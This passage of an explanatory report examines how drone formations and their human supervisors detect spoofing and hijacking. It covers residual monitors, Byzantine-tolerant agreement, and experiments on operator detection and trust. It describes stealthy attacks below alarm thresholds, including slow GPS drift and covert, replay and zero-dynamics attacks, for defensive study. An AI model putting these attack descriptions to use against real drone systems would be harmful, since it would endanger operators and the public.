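| 12 metres | about 1 | 23 seconds | 75% |

With a threshold of 6 metres, an hour of patrol would produce more than four hours of work for the officer. At 12 metres, the officer would have almost no false alarms, but the monitor would miss three shifts out of four. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better sensors or a better model can reduce both. If the standard deviation fell to 1.5 metres, a threshold of 6 metres would give about one false alarm an hour and miss fewer than 1 per cent of the shifts. The monitor could also wait for several large residuals before sounding the alarm, which reduces false alarms from brief noise but gives the attacker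 more time.

An alarm should also identify the drone at fault. *Distributed Unknown-Input-Observers for Cyber Attack Detection and Isolation in Formation Flying UAVs* (Negash, Kim and Choi, 2017) proposes that each drone run a bank of observers, programs that estimate the state of the whole formation. Each observer ignores disturbances from one drone but reacts to disturbances from all the others. If drone 3 is compromised, every observer's residual should grow except that of the observer that ignores drone 3, which identifies drone 3 as the source. The other drones can then drop it from their network and keep formation. The method works only if the disturbance affects something that the observing drone measures.

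### Attacks that stay below the threshold

A stealthy attack keeps the residual too small to set off the alarm, most simply by introducing the error slowly. Suppose an adversary shifts the satellite position that drone 3 receives by an extra half metre every second. The drone's software treats the shift as ordinary drift and steers against it, so its telemetry stays close to the patrol line while the aircraft moves away, ending up 300 metres off the line after ten minutes. Each new reading differs from the prediction by about half a metre, far below a 9-metre threshold. The monitor then corrects its estimate to fit the false reading, so the error does not build up in the residual.

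At half a metre per second, the adversary would need almost four and a half hours to move drone 3 the eight kilometres in the original example. An independent channel, such as radar that places a drone to within 200 metres, could begin to reveal the error after about seven minutes. A residual monitor still helps the officer because it forces the adversary to choose between moving the drone quickly and staying undetected.

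Other attacks avoid this choice. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2022), in *Detection of Stealthy Adversaries for Networked Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, define stealth more strictly: the control centre's readings must match those of a formation that nobody has attacked. A lower threshold doesn't help against such an attack, and neither does a cleverer statistical test, because any calculation on identical readings gives an identical result. They describe three ways to achieve this:

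- In a covert attack, the adversary pushes a drone off course and subtracts the effect of the push from the readings sent to the control centre. This requires an exact model of the formation.
- In a replay attack, the adversary records readings while the formation hovers, then sends the recording to the control centre while jamming disrupts the drones. This requires no model.
- In a zero-dynamics attack, the adversary leaves the readings alone and pushes several drones at once, in proportions that cancel out at the positions the control centre monitors. A drone elsewhere in the formation moves away faster and faster. This requires a model of the formation and works only if the control centre's measurements are incomplete.

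### Changing the links to expose an attack

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani propose a defence for the control centre in which the drones switch to a different pattern of communication links. To keep formation, each drone compares its position with those of the teammates it hears from and steers to correct the difference, so a push on one drone spreads through the links. An adversary planning a zero-dynamics attack calculates pushes that cancel at the monitored positions for one pattern of links. After a switch, the pushes spread differently and may no longer cancel, which would produce a residual.

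The researchers also gave two drones local monitors, which used the positions of neighbouring drones directly rather than through the control-centre channel that the adversary could alter. Together, the two drones' neighbours made up the whole team.

Five small quadrotors flew in an indoor area of 6 by 4 metres. The control centre monitored the positions of only two of them. Whenever a local monitor detected an attack, the drones changed their links.

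| Attack | Local monitor | Control centre after the links changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-dynamics attack through drones 1, 4 and 5 | Detected it at 3.2 seconds | Missed it; drone 4 hit the safety net at about 9.8 seconds |
| Zero-dynamics attack through the same drones, with a switch to different links | Detected it at 5.1 seconds | Detected it at 5.6 seconds |
| Covert attack on drone 2, starting at 5 seconds | Detected it at 6.4 seconds | Missed it |

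Changing the links exposed the attack to the control centre in only one of the three experiments, and in that one a local monitor had already found the attack and triggered the change. The links could also change on a schedule, with no alarm needed, but the first experiment shows that some changes don't expose the attack. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani explain that the new pattern of links must meet certain mathematical conditions, which the change in that experiment did not.

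The local monitors detected all three attacks, but under favourable conditions. Ten motion-capture cameras supplied accurate positions, and a central computer ran both the monitors and the formation control. The adversary altered the drones' control signals but did not tamper with the monitors. In the first experiment, drone 1 was one of the compromised drones, and its monitor detected the attack. An adversary who had rewritten drone 1's software could have switched that monitor off. Drones over the sea would not have these cameras, and a drone that learned its neighbours' positions by radio would have to rely on the positions they sent.

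### Agreement when some messages are false

Drones that rely on each other's messages need a way to cope with a Byzantine unit, which may send any false message, including different messages to different teammates. The name comes from a puzzle about generals besieging a city, some of them traitors, that the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982. They showed that a group with ordinary, unsigned messages can guarantee agreement despite f Byzantine units only if its total size n satisfies

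n ≥ 3f + 1

Four units can therefore tolerate one Byzantine unit, seven can tolerate two, and three can tolerate none.

To see why three drones are too few, suppose drone 1 passes on an order to search either east or west, and drones 2 and 3 must both search the same area. Drone 2 receives "east" from drone 1. It asks drone 3 what drone 1 sent, and drone 3 replies "west". Drone 1 may have sent two different orders, or drone 3 may be misreporting the one it received. Drone 2 gets the same two messages in both cases, so it has no rule for working out which drone is at fault.

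A fourth drone solves the problem. Drones 2, 3 and 4 send each other the order they received from drone 1, and each follows the majority. If drone 3 misreports the order, drone 2 still has "east" from drone 1 and drone 4. If drone 1 sends "east" to two drones and "west" to the other, all three sound drones end up with the same three messages and make the same choice. They may still all search the wrong area, because the procedure doesn't check whether the order is correct.

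Messages must also reach the drones by separate routes. Negash and colleagues cite a result that, in a network with f malicious units, one unit can detect the faults of all the others if each unit it does not hear directly can reach it by at least 2f routes with no relay in common. If every message from the eastern sector passes through drone 3, adding drones to that sector will not help.

Signing messages relaxes the 3f + 1 requirement. A digital signature lets a drone prove who wrote a message and that nobody has changed it since. If drone 1 signs "east", drone 3 cannot pass on a forged "west", and if drone 1 signs both orders, the contradiction exposes it. Three drones can then tolerate one Byzantine unit if messages arrive within a known time. If jamming can delay them for an unknown time, the 3f + 1 requirement returns. Signatures also don't prove that a message is true, since a drone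 with a spoofed receiver will correctly sign a false position. Negash and colleagues similarly warn against relying on encryption alone, because an adversary can spoof satellite signals without breaking any code.

The officer may need fewer drones than the bound suggests. If the ship receives every drone's reports directly and its own computer is sound, it can compare them. Suppose drones 1, 2 and 4 each measure the position of drone 3 with their own sensors. If at most one of them sends a false measurement, the two that agree within the sensors' accuracy are right.

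### Averaging without the extremes

Drones may need to agree on a number, such as the length of a ship several of them can see. If they average their estimates, a single Byzantine unit can move the result by any amount. A rule called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced) prevents this by discarding extreme values. The designer chooses F, the largest number of Byzantine neighbours a drone should tolerate. Each drone then sorts the values from its neighbours, discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest below it, and averages the rest with its own. If there are fewer than F values on one side, it discards all of them. The drones repeat this until their values converge.

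Suppose a drone estimates the ship's length at 101 metres, its neighbours send 99, 100, 102 and 400, and F = 1. The drone discards the highest value above its own, 400, and the lowest value below its own, 99. It then averages 100, 102 and its own 101 to get 101 metres. A plain average of all five values would have been 160.4 metres.

A subtler adversary might send 101.9 instead of 400. The drone would then discard 102 and keep the false value, for an average just under 101. This does little harm, because a false value that survives cannot be higher than every genuine one. If a false high value survives, the drone must have discarded F values at least as high. At most F neighbours are Byzantine and one of them sent the surviving value, so at least one of the discarded values was genuine. The same argument applies to low values.

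The guarantee fails if F is too small. With F = 1 and neighbours that send 99, 100, 400 and 400, the drone discards 99 and only one of the 400s, and its estimate jumps to about 200 metres. But a larger F discards more genuine information. Even with F = 1, a drone that receives only one value above its own and one below discards both and gains no information, so the rule also needs a well-connected network.

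W-MSR also favours the majority over a drone that has better information. If drone 4 alone has flown close enough to see that the "ship" is two boats side by side, its estimate of 50 metres is an extreme value and its neighbours discard it. The officer should therefore be able to see the discarded values as well as the average.

### A flaw shared by every unit

All these comparisons assume that only a few units are compromised, which is reasonable if the adversary has to break into each drone separately. If each of the four drones has an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that two or more are compromised is about 0.06 per cent. But if the drones share software that has a 1 per cent chance of containing the adversary's code, there is a 1 per cent chance that all four are compromised, which is about 17 times as high. No value of F that suits a team of four protects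 against the compromise of all four drones.

Agreement among the drones can mislead the officer if they share a flaw. If an update installs on only three of four drones and makes them send the same false position for a hostile boat, W-MSR treats the unaffected drone as the outlier.

False satellite signals can have a similar effect without any change to the software. Each drone in Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani's formation steers by the difference between its own position and a neighbour's. If spoofing adds the same error d to both positions, the error cancels, since (p₁ + d) − (p₂ + d) = p₁ − p₂. The whole formation then moves off course while keeping its shape.

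Armed forces could reduce the danger by giving the drones different software, receivers and suppliers, so that one flaw would not affect them all. This would make comparisons between drones more informative, but it would also add to the officer's work. Olsen and Goodrich regard mixed teams as a serious problem for the operator, who has to recall what each kind of robot can do when switching between them. If this recall added 5 seconds to each 10-second interaction, fan-out would fall from 7 to 5, not counting any time spent checking positions.

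## Experiments: can operators tell that a drone has been hijacked?

The 15-second check in the fan-out calculation is only worth the time if the officer usually reaches the right answer. Researchers at Duke University measured how often volunteers could correctly tell whether an adversary was steering a drone off course by GPS spoofing, using the drone's camera as an independent channel.

### Comparing the camera with the map

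The researchers built a simulator called RESCHU-SA, a security version of an older program for studying how one person supervises several drones. The simulator's map places each drone at the position its satellite receiver reports, while the camera view shows the ground beneath its true position. After a simulated attack on a drone, the map shows a false position, and the streets in the camera view no longer match it.

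Thirty-six people aged 19 to 34 took part. Each worked through a tutorial, practised for 18 minutes and then completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. The researchers varied which session came first.

| | Three drones | Six drones |
|---|---|---|
| Targets to visit | 6 | 9 |
| Warnings of a real attack | 3 | 5 |
| False warnings | 3 | 4 |

Detecting attacks was a side job. Participants mainly sent drones to targets, counted the road intersections there through the camera, and steered around 21 hazard areas that appeared and disappeared at random. In an attack, the drone turned 30 to 60 degrees to the left or right. A message naming the drone followed 10 to 20 seconds later. The participant then had to:

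1. Open the camera view of the named drone.
2. Look for a recognisable feature, such as an unusual road junction, and see whether the map has it in the same place. If nothing stands out, the participant could send the drone somewhere more distinctive.
3. Decide whether an adversary has hijacked the drone. If so, override its controls and send it home. If not, let it carry on.

### How often the participants were right

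Participants recognised 78 per cent of the real attacks and 84 per cent of the false warnings, so about 81 per cent of their verdicts were correct. Answering "hijacked" every time would have scored 53 per cent, because 8 of the 15 warnings were real.

Participants made no mistakes in 23 of the 72 sessions. In another 24, they scored above 80 per cent, which means they made one mistake, since each session had six or nine warnings. They made at least two mistakes in the remaining 25 sessions, about a third of the total.

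Twelve of the 36 participants permanently lost at least one drone to the adversary. The researchers report this as 17 per cent of participants, but it is 33 per cent. They probably divided by the 72 sessions instead. The corrected figure is less reassuring, since it means one participant in three lost a drone in little more than half an hour.

Participants who took longer to decide were right less often (a correlation of −0.375). The researchers infer that early detection is better, but the correlation doesn't show that the same person would have done better by hurrying. Hard cases take longer, and a person who struggles to match a picture to a map may be both slow and wrong.

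Participants with more video game experience were better at detecting hijackings. The two who played daily judged every warning correctly, while seven of the twelve who lost drones had no gaming experience. Two people are too few to say much about daily players, and the experiment can't separate the effect of gaming from whatever draws people to games. The researchers suggest selecting operators with similar experience or training operators in the skill.

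Doubling the number of drones had no measurable effect on how often participants judged warnings correctly, but it increased hazard-area damage from 9.6 to 31.4 on the simulator's scale. If those figures are totals for the fleet, damage per drone rose from 3.2 to 5.2, so the larger fleet explains only part of the increase. The warnings may explain why the two tasks differed. Participants received a message identifying which drone to check, but they had to notice for themselves when a hazard appeared on a drone's route. Participants who spent more time counting intersections judged fewer warnings correctly, so attention still mattered for detection.

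### What a verdict of "hijacked" is worth

The officer needs a different number from the ones the experiment measured. The 78 per cent is the chance that a participant says "hijacked" when the drone is hijacked. The officer wants to know the chance that drone 3 is hijacked when someone says so, and that also depends on the base rate, the share of warnings that are real:

chance that "hijacked" is right = (0.78 × share real) / (0.78 × share real + 0.16 × share false)

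In the experiment, 53 per cent of warnings were real. The share could be far lower in actual use, because an automatic monitor watches many normal drones for every hijacked one. The table applies the participants' accuracy to 1,000 warnings.

| Share of warnings that are real | Hijacked drones judged hijacked | Sound drones judged hijacked | Chance that "hijacked" is right | Chance that "sound" is right |
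|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 416 | 75 | 85% | 77% |
| 5% | 39 | 152 | 20% | 99% |
| 1% | 8 | 158 | 5% | 99.7% |

If 5 per cent of warnings are real, an officer who recalls every drone judged hijacked will bring back about four sound drones for each hijacked one. A verdict of "sound" becomes very reliable, but mainly because 95 per cent of the drones were sound to begin with.

A second check can make a verdict of "hijacked" much more reliable. Each such verdict multiplies the odds that the drone is hijacked by 0.78/0.16, or about 4.9. Starting from 5 per cent, one verdict gives 20 per cent, two give 56 per cent and three give 86 per cent. This holds only if the checks err independently. A second look through the same camera at the same stretch of road would probably repeat the first mistake, whereas a radar fix would fail for other reasons. The officer could therefore call the radar operator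 after the first verdict, and wait until other sources agree before taking drastic steps such as shooting the drone down.

The accuracies might also change with the base rate of attacks. Participants saw real attacks about as often as false warnings. An officer who has found 19 of the last 20 warnings to be false would probably become slower to conclude that a drone has been hijacked, and so would misjudge fewer sound drones but miss more attacks.

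### Roads, coastlines and buildings

The features that participants looked for in the camera view matter to anyone designing a check. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues sorted 641 attempts to locate a drone by the kind of feature the participant used. Only 540 warnings were scheduled, so some must have led to more than one attempt.

| Feature compared | Share of attempts | Error rate |
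|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Changes of terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks, such as a distinctive building | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Participants had the lowest error rate when they used roads, but chance could produce a gap this large in samples like these. They also chose which features to use, and may have used terrain or buildings mostly where the roads were unhelpful.

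Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, studied how participants checked whether a drone had been hijacked. They used a hidden Markov model, which infers the unseen stages of a person's work from the sequence of their actions, and found two dominant strategies. The two did not differ significantly in how often they led to the right answer, so there is no strong case yet for training officers to use one over the other.

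The officer's four drones patrol the sea, where there are no roads. For most of the patrol, drone 3's camera would show water that looks the same on the patrol line as it does eight kilometres to the north, so the Duke accuracies do not apply to that view. The officer could copy the participants who sent drones to more distinctive places, and order drone 3 to fly past a headland or a ship whose position the radar has already fixed. If its receiver is spoofed, the drone will steer for the wrong point, and the headland won't appear on camera when expected from the map.

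### A game against a hidden adversary

Software could route the drone through places where a check is easier, but the planner doesn't know where the drone really is. *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) treats the problem as a game on a grid. The drone and its operator are one player, and the other is a stealthy adversary who can turn each move by at most one compass direction. If the drone tries to fly north, the adversary can let it go north or push it north-west or north-east. Only the adversary sees the drone's true position.

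After one move north, the drone could be in any of three squares. After k moves north without a check, it could be in any of 2k + 1 squares, assuming no map edge limits its movement. After four such moves, it could be in any of nine squares, although the map shows it in only one.

Standard programs for solving such games assume that every player sees the whole board. Given this game, a program might produce a plan such as "turn west if the adversary has pushed the drone east", which is useless to a drone that can't tell whether anyone has pushed it. Elfar, Wang and Pajic get round this by changing the order of play:

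1. The drone makes several moves, and its estimated position changes accordingly.
2. The operator carries out a check.
3. Only now does the adversary make the delayed moves, one for each move of the drone, which settle the true position.
4. The check succeeds with a probability that depends on both the estimated and the true position. If it succeeds, the true position replaces the estimate and a new round starts from there. If it fails, the game discards the adversary's moves and the drone continues from its old estimate.

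In the reordered game, the drone chooses its route before the adversary moves, so the plan cannot depend on the adversary's moves. The researchers prove that every course of play in the original game that starts and ends with the true position known has an equally probable counterpart in the reordered game. Ordinary solving programs can then find the plan.

The reordering lets the adversary move last, after seeing the drone's whole route. A plan that works against this adversary also works against a weaker one, but it may be more cautious than necessary. The researchers acknowledge that for some problems the method may find no acceptable plan.

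### Choosing the route and the moment for a check

Elfar and colleagues used this game to build a planner that chooses both the drone's route and when the operator should check its position. From each starting square, the planner looks for the route with the best chance of avoiding hazards until the drone reaches a checkpoint and a check succeeds. It then repeats the search from every square where the next round could begin.

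To estimate whether a check will succeed, the researchers asked people to rate the similarity of 100 pairs of places from 1 to 5, then trained a program to predict these ratings from roads, terrain and landmarks. The planner treats places that look alike as ones an operator will probably confuse. This is sensible, but the resulting probabilities are based on how similar pictures looked to survey respondents, not on success rates in the 641 attempts, and they leave out operators' workload and skill.

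In a test on a 10 by 10 grid, the guaranteed chance of a correct check fell as the drone flew further without being checked. But each check takes some of the officer's time. Waiting until the sixth move was a reasonable compromise, because checking then required less of a detour than checking at nearby moves. Even so, the planner could not guarantee any chance of reaching the target against the worst possible attack unless the drone had more than four checks on its way.

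The delayed-action paper includes a similar test on an 8 by 8 grid, with success probabilities that the researchers themselves assigned. Three checks were enough, and the chance of reaching the target ranged from 33.7 to 94.4 per cent, depending on what the adversary did. An officer facing a capable adversary could count on only the lower figure.

Planning time grows steeply with the number of moves between checks. On the larger grid, the computer took 13 seconds to build the model for four moves and about an hour and a half for eight. A ship could prepare such plans before launch, but would struggle to redo them in flight if a new hazard appeared.

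For the final evaluation, the researchers showed people sets of three aerial pictures. One showed the target, another showed a place an attacked drone could reach only from the shortest route, and the third showed a place it could reach only from the planner's safest route. Participants chose which of the two other places was easier to tell apart from the target. One group chose each about equally often, and its members said they had been short of time and had mostly picked the upper picture. The other group, whose members felt they had enough time, chose the place from the safest route more often.

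This is weak support for the planner. The paper doesn't give the number of participants or explain how the researchers divided them into groups. If they divided them after seeing the answers, the difference between the groups means little. Nobody supervised a drone using the planner's advice, so we don't know whether an officer who followed it would catch more attacks. The first group's difficulties could also recur, because an officer with four drones may be just as short of time.

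### Limits of the Duke experiment

Every attack in the experiment came with a warning. The researchers knew that people lose vigilance and overlook changes on a screen, but chose not to study whether participants would notice an attack without a warning. Their figures therefore apply to an officer who has already been told which drone to suspect.

The attacks were also abrupt, with hijacked drones turning by at least 30 degrees. The researchers cite evidence that people can detect a difference in direction of about 1.8 degrees on average. The slow stealthy attack described earlier would change drone 3's heading by only about 0.6 degrees, so the officer would have to wait for the position error to grow. Duke University lists stealthy attacks among the simulator's settings, so a later experiment could test this directly.

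In the experiment, the camera feed was always accurate and a participant's override always worked. Both assumptions fit GPS spoofing, but the experiment gives no evidence about a drone with altered software, which could also falsify the camera feed.

The participants were not trained crews either. Trained crews might do better than 78 per cent, as the researchers expect. But a crew six hours into an uneventful patrol might do worse than a volunteer in an 18-minute session who knows that attacks are coming.

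### Pilots who received no warning

No direct replication of the Duke experiment appears to have been published by October 2026. The closest recent study, by Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, removed the warning but put the participants in a crewed aircraft. Thirty student pilots flew a simulated Cessna 172 through three attacks:

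- On a flight between two Florida airports, false distances and courses on the main display led towards a different airport. A second screen still showed the aircraft's true position on a map, because the researchers could not falsify it.
- On an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, a false heading led towards the parallel runway while the speed reading rose.
- After take-off from Daytona Beach, the speed reading dropped to zero.

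Pilots responded to the anomaly after 47 seconds on average. In that time, a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers more than two kilometres. All the participants seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, and pilots at every level of experience showed little awareness of spoofing.

It was reasonable for the pilots to suspect a faulty instrument first. In two of the three scenarios, the researchers falsified the indicated airspeed, which a real Cessna measures from air pressure and which satellite spoofing would not normally change. The flight between the two airports is the fairer test because it used false navigation data and left the pilots an accurate map to compare with the main display.

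Average response times fell from 52 seconds for beginners to 42 seconds for the most advanced students. Durieux and colleagues report a very strong effect of experience (F = 221.90), but the calculation looks mistaken. Comparing the level numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times gives nearly the same F, and that comparison does not test whether experience affects response time. The ten-second difference may still be real, but the reported test does not support it.

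The researchers also looked for habits of thought that might explain the errors. A single analyst, using an unvalidated method, judged that pilots at all levels tended to look for evidence that fitted their first explanation, and that the less experienced ones concentrated too much on the GPS display. The researchers present these judgements only as ideas for further study.

The more experienced pilots were more likely to use the radio when they were unsure what was wrong, which bears directly on the officer's choices. In a real flight, a controller with radar might have told them that they were off course. The researchers left out air traffic control to isolate the pilots' own reactions, so the results don't show how many of the deceived pilots would have corrected their course with a radar fix.

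## Experiments: how one faulty aircraft changes trust in the rest

Suppose a radar fix confirms that drone 3 is eight kilometres off its patrol line. The officer must now decide how far to believe the reports from drones 1, 2 and 4. Psychologists have two hypotheses about what people do in this position. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, explains them using the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. Under component-specific trust, the driver loses trust only in the cruise control, while under system-wide trust, the driver also loses trust in the car's other automatic functions. Researchers call this loss of trust in the working parts the pull-down effect.

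The difference matters because checks take time. In the earlier fan-out example, each drone took up 14 per cent of the officer's time without checks and 29 per cent with a 15-second check on every visit. If the officer checked only drone 3, the four drones would take up 72 per cent of the officer's time. Checking all four would raise that to 118 per cent, so the officer would have to neglect something.

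### From gauges to drones

The first evidence for system-wide trust came from experiments with instruments. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) asked 36 people to monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into a single estimate of the whole system's reliability.

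Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, studied this question with a team of four simulated drones, whose software labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, appears to describe the same experiment, with 161 students. For some students, drone 1 was right only 70 per cent of the time, while the other three were always right. Participants could accept a label or look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. The researchers told some participants each drone's accuracy beforehand and gave them feedback after every response.

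Participants who had a faulty drone but no such information trusted all four drones about equally and checked each drone's labels about equally often. This may reflect system-wide trust, or they may not have known which drone was making the mistakes. Informed participants, who did know, gave trust ratings closer to each drone's real accuracy, but their decisions were only slightly better than those of the uninformed group.

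Walliser and colleagues instead emphasise that participants who were told which drone was inaccurate rated the other drones as less trustworthy, although these were always right. These participants also checked labels more often and for longer. The two accounts are compatible if informed participants rated the accurate drones above drone 1 but below the drones in a faultless fleet. Either way, telling people which drone was at fault did not fully restore their use of the others.

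The effect has also appeared when people have more to do. In a master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable.

### Fighter pilots with simulated wingmen

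Experienced pilots gave a different result. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, summarises an experiment that Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues published as *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots each flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator with four collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). In four of the six scenarios, one CCA made an error.

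Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, describe the design of an experiment that was still collecting data. The faulty aircraft lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one aircraft to strike an important ground target. Pilots also rated their trust, their workload and the severity of the error on seven-point scales.

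Each pilot therefore made 24 observations: 4 of a faulty aircraft, 12 of a sound aircraft flying with a faulty one, and 8 of an aircraft in a faultless group. The researchers found no significant loss of trust in the sound aircraft that flew with a faulty one. Pilots reported a higher workload for the faulty aircraft, and those who trusted an aircraft more tended to report a lower workload.

The result is evidence against a large pull-down effect in this setting, but the study could have missed a smaller one. If the loss of trust varied between pilots with a standard deviation of one point, a simple comparison of 13 people would have less than a 50% chance of detecting an average loss of half a point. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that other researchers needed to replicate the result.

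### Why pilots and lay participants may differ

Lyons and colleagues suggest that expertise helps pilots judge each aircraft separately. This is plausible because pilots fly with wingmen of differing ability and know that one aircraft can drift out of formation while the rest work properly. People without this knowledge have less basis for such distinctions. When lay airline passengers in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* considered a failure of the oxygen masks, their trust in unrelated devices on the aircraft fell, in most cases, nearly as much as their trust in the masks.

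However, the studies also differed in the errors people saw. The pilots saw a brief, visible lapse, and someone identified the aircraft for them if they missed it. The students dealt with wrong labels, which they could discover only from a photograph or feedback. A wrong label could also lead a student to make a wrong decision, whereas a lagging aircraft soon caught up. An experiment that gave pilots and students the same task and the same error would show how much of the gap comes from expertise.

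In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each direct four collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) against air defences from the same F-16 simulator. The experiment varied the accuracy of a score that combined sensor data from all the aircraft, so it did not test whether one faulty aircraft lowers trust in the rest.

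### When the other drones deserve less trust

Psychologists usually treat the pull-down effect as a mistake, because the other units in their experiments work properly. An officer cannot assume the same of drones 1, 2 and 4. Whether they deserve less trust depends on what went wrong with drone 3.

Suppose an adversary can compromise drones only by breaking into each one separately, with a 1 per cent chance of success each time. If the officer learns that drone 3 is compromised, the chance that drone 1 is compromised remains 1 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that the adversary has altered the software that all four drones share. Discovering that drone 3 is compromised then raises the chance for drone 1 from about 2 to 51 per cent, because altered shared software is about as likely as a separate break-in to be the cause. Even if the chance of altered shared software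 is only 0.1 per cent, the discovery raises the chance for drone 1 from 1.1 to 10 per cent.

An officer who judged each drone separately, as the pilots did, would therefore be correct after an ordinary fault but could be badly wrong after a malicious update. Shaw notes that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only when the parts of a system differ in function.

The officer needs to decide how much trust to withdraw, and from which drones, based on the likely cause of the fault. If a part has broken on drone 3, the other drones need extra checks only if they carry parts from the same batch. If software that the drones share has been altered, the officer has reason to doubt everything reported by any drone running it.

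In some scenarios of the fighter-pilot experiment, all four aircraft had the same type name, either "SNAKE" or "LION", and in others there were two of each. Pilots' trust did not differ significantly between the mixed and uniform groups. Lyons thought the scenario might have given them too little reason to use the distinction. After a suspected attack, an officer would have good reason to use it, because aircraft of the same type are more likely to share a flaw. A display could help by showing which aircraft have the same software version, receiver and supplier.

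### Swarms that lose some of their robots

In 2020, August Capiola and colleagues showed people recordings of robot swarms, in which many robots coordinate by following simple rules about their neighbours. The swarms searched for targets while some of their robots degraded. People were more willing to rely on a swarm when 5 or 15 per cent of its robots had degraded than when 20 or 50 per cent had, and one failure in a fleet of four is 25 per cent.

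These participants only watched, and the swarm's performance did not affect their pay. Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues changed both conditions in *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*. Twenty-three people each supervised a swarm of 256 robots in six three-minute trials and earned 10 cents for every target the swarm found. One minute into each trial, some robots degraded, and participants could then change the swarm's heading once. The researchers treated a longer wait before changing the heading as a sign of greater reliance.

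| Robots degraded | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Intention to rely (1 to 5) | Seconds before intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33 |
| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19 |
| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25 |
| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26 |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 29 |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14 |

Trust was lower when 50 per cent of the robots were degraded than when 5 per cent were, but none of the three measures changed significantly with the share of degraded robots. The pandemic had halted data collection, and Hamdan and colleagues calculate that their sample could reliably detect only effects somewhat larger than those they observed. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the 2020 result or give much reason to reject it.

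People who considered a swarm trustworthy also tended to say they would rely on it (a correlation of 0.35), but neither rating was related to how soon they intervened. A navy that surveyed its officers about their trust in drones might therefore learn little about when they would take over. How soon someone intervenes is also an imperfect measure of trust, since a person may change a swarm's heading to help it rather than because they distrust it.

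These results are also hard to call a pull-down effect because the questions concerned the whole swarm, and a swarm that has lost half its robots may well be less capable. A later online experiment partly addressed this by controlling for the number of targets each swarm found. People still intended to rely less on swarms with more degraded robots, and rated them as less cohesive and less efficient at exploring. This supports the idea that visible failures reduce trust by more than the loss in performance justifies. But a swarm that finds as many targets with half its robots gone has fewer to spare if more fail, so some of the extra caution may be sensible.

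### Judging a swarm by how it moves

Visible failures may strongly affect trust because operators cannot easily see how well a swarm is searching. *Predicting trust in human control of swarms via inverse reinforcement learning* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2017) studied people who remotely controlled a swarm on a search mission. Operators tended to base decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics rather than its task performance, which they could not clearly perceive. The researchers then trained a program to predict an operator's trust from these characteristics. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2020) reports that such programs reduced prediction error by up to 39.6 per cent compared with an existing model when people steered the swarm by hand, and by up to 28.8 per cent when it steered itself.

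*Is something amiss?* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2021) mentions a case in which the swarms with the most degraded robots found the most targets, yet people were least willing to trust them. The paper's own experiment tested whether people could detect degradation in 21 thirty-second clips. The share of degraded robots affected people's estimates and confidence, but not in the steady way the researchers had expected, so even the visible signs are an unreliable guide to how much of a swarm is degraded.

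This way of judging would favour an adversary who made drone 3 look normal. The drone could hold its altitude, keep its spacing and turn neatly at the end of each patrol line while its altered software deleted every sighting of a hostile boat. Drone 1 might lose the officer's trust by bouncing around in gusty wind, even though its reports were accurate.

By contrast, *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* found that performance and reliability influenced trust more than the style of motion did, in 20 trials with novice users of a robotic cloakroom. This is probably because cloakroom users can easily tell whether the robots have done their job. An officer whose drone reports an empty sea can't easily tell whether it missed a boat, so to judge its performance the officer needs cases with a known answer, such as a friendly boat that the drone should find on its patrol.

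Passive monitoring may harm judgement less than its effect on vigilance suggests. In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues (2018) found that people's trust followed the swarm's performance more closely when they only monitored it than when they also steered it. People changed the swarm's degree of autonomy when their trust was low.

### Displays of plans, reasons and uncertainty

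Showing what machines are trying to do is one way to help people judge them on more than their appearance. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model for such displays, called Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency. Its three levels, which correspond to the three levels of situation awareness, show the machine's current actions and plans, its reasoning, and its predictions. According to Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, the third level also includes the chance of success and the uncertainty in the predictions.

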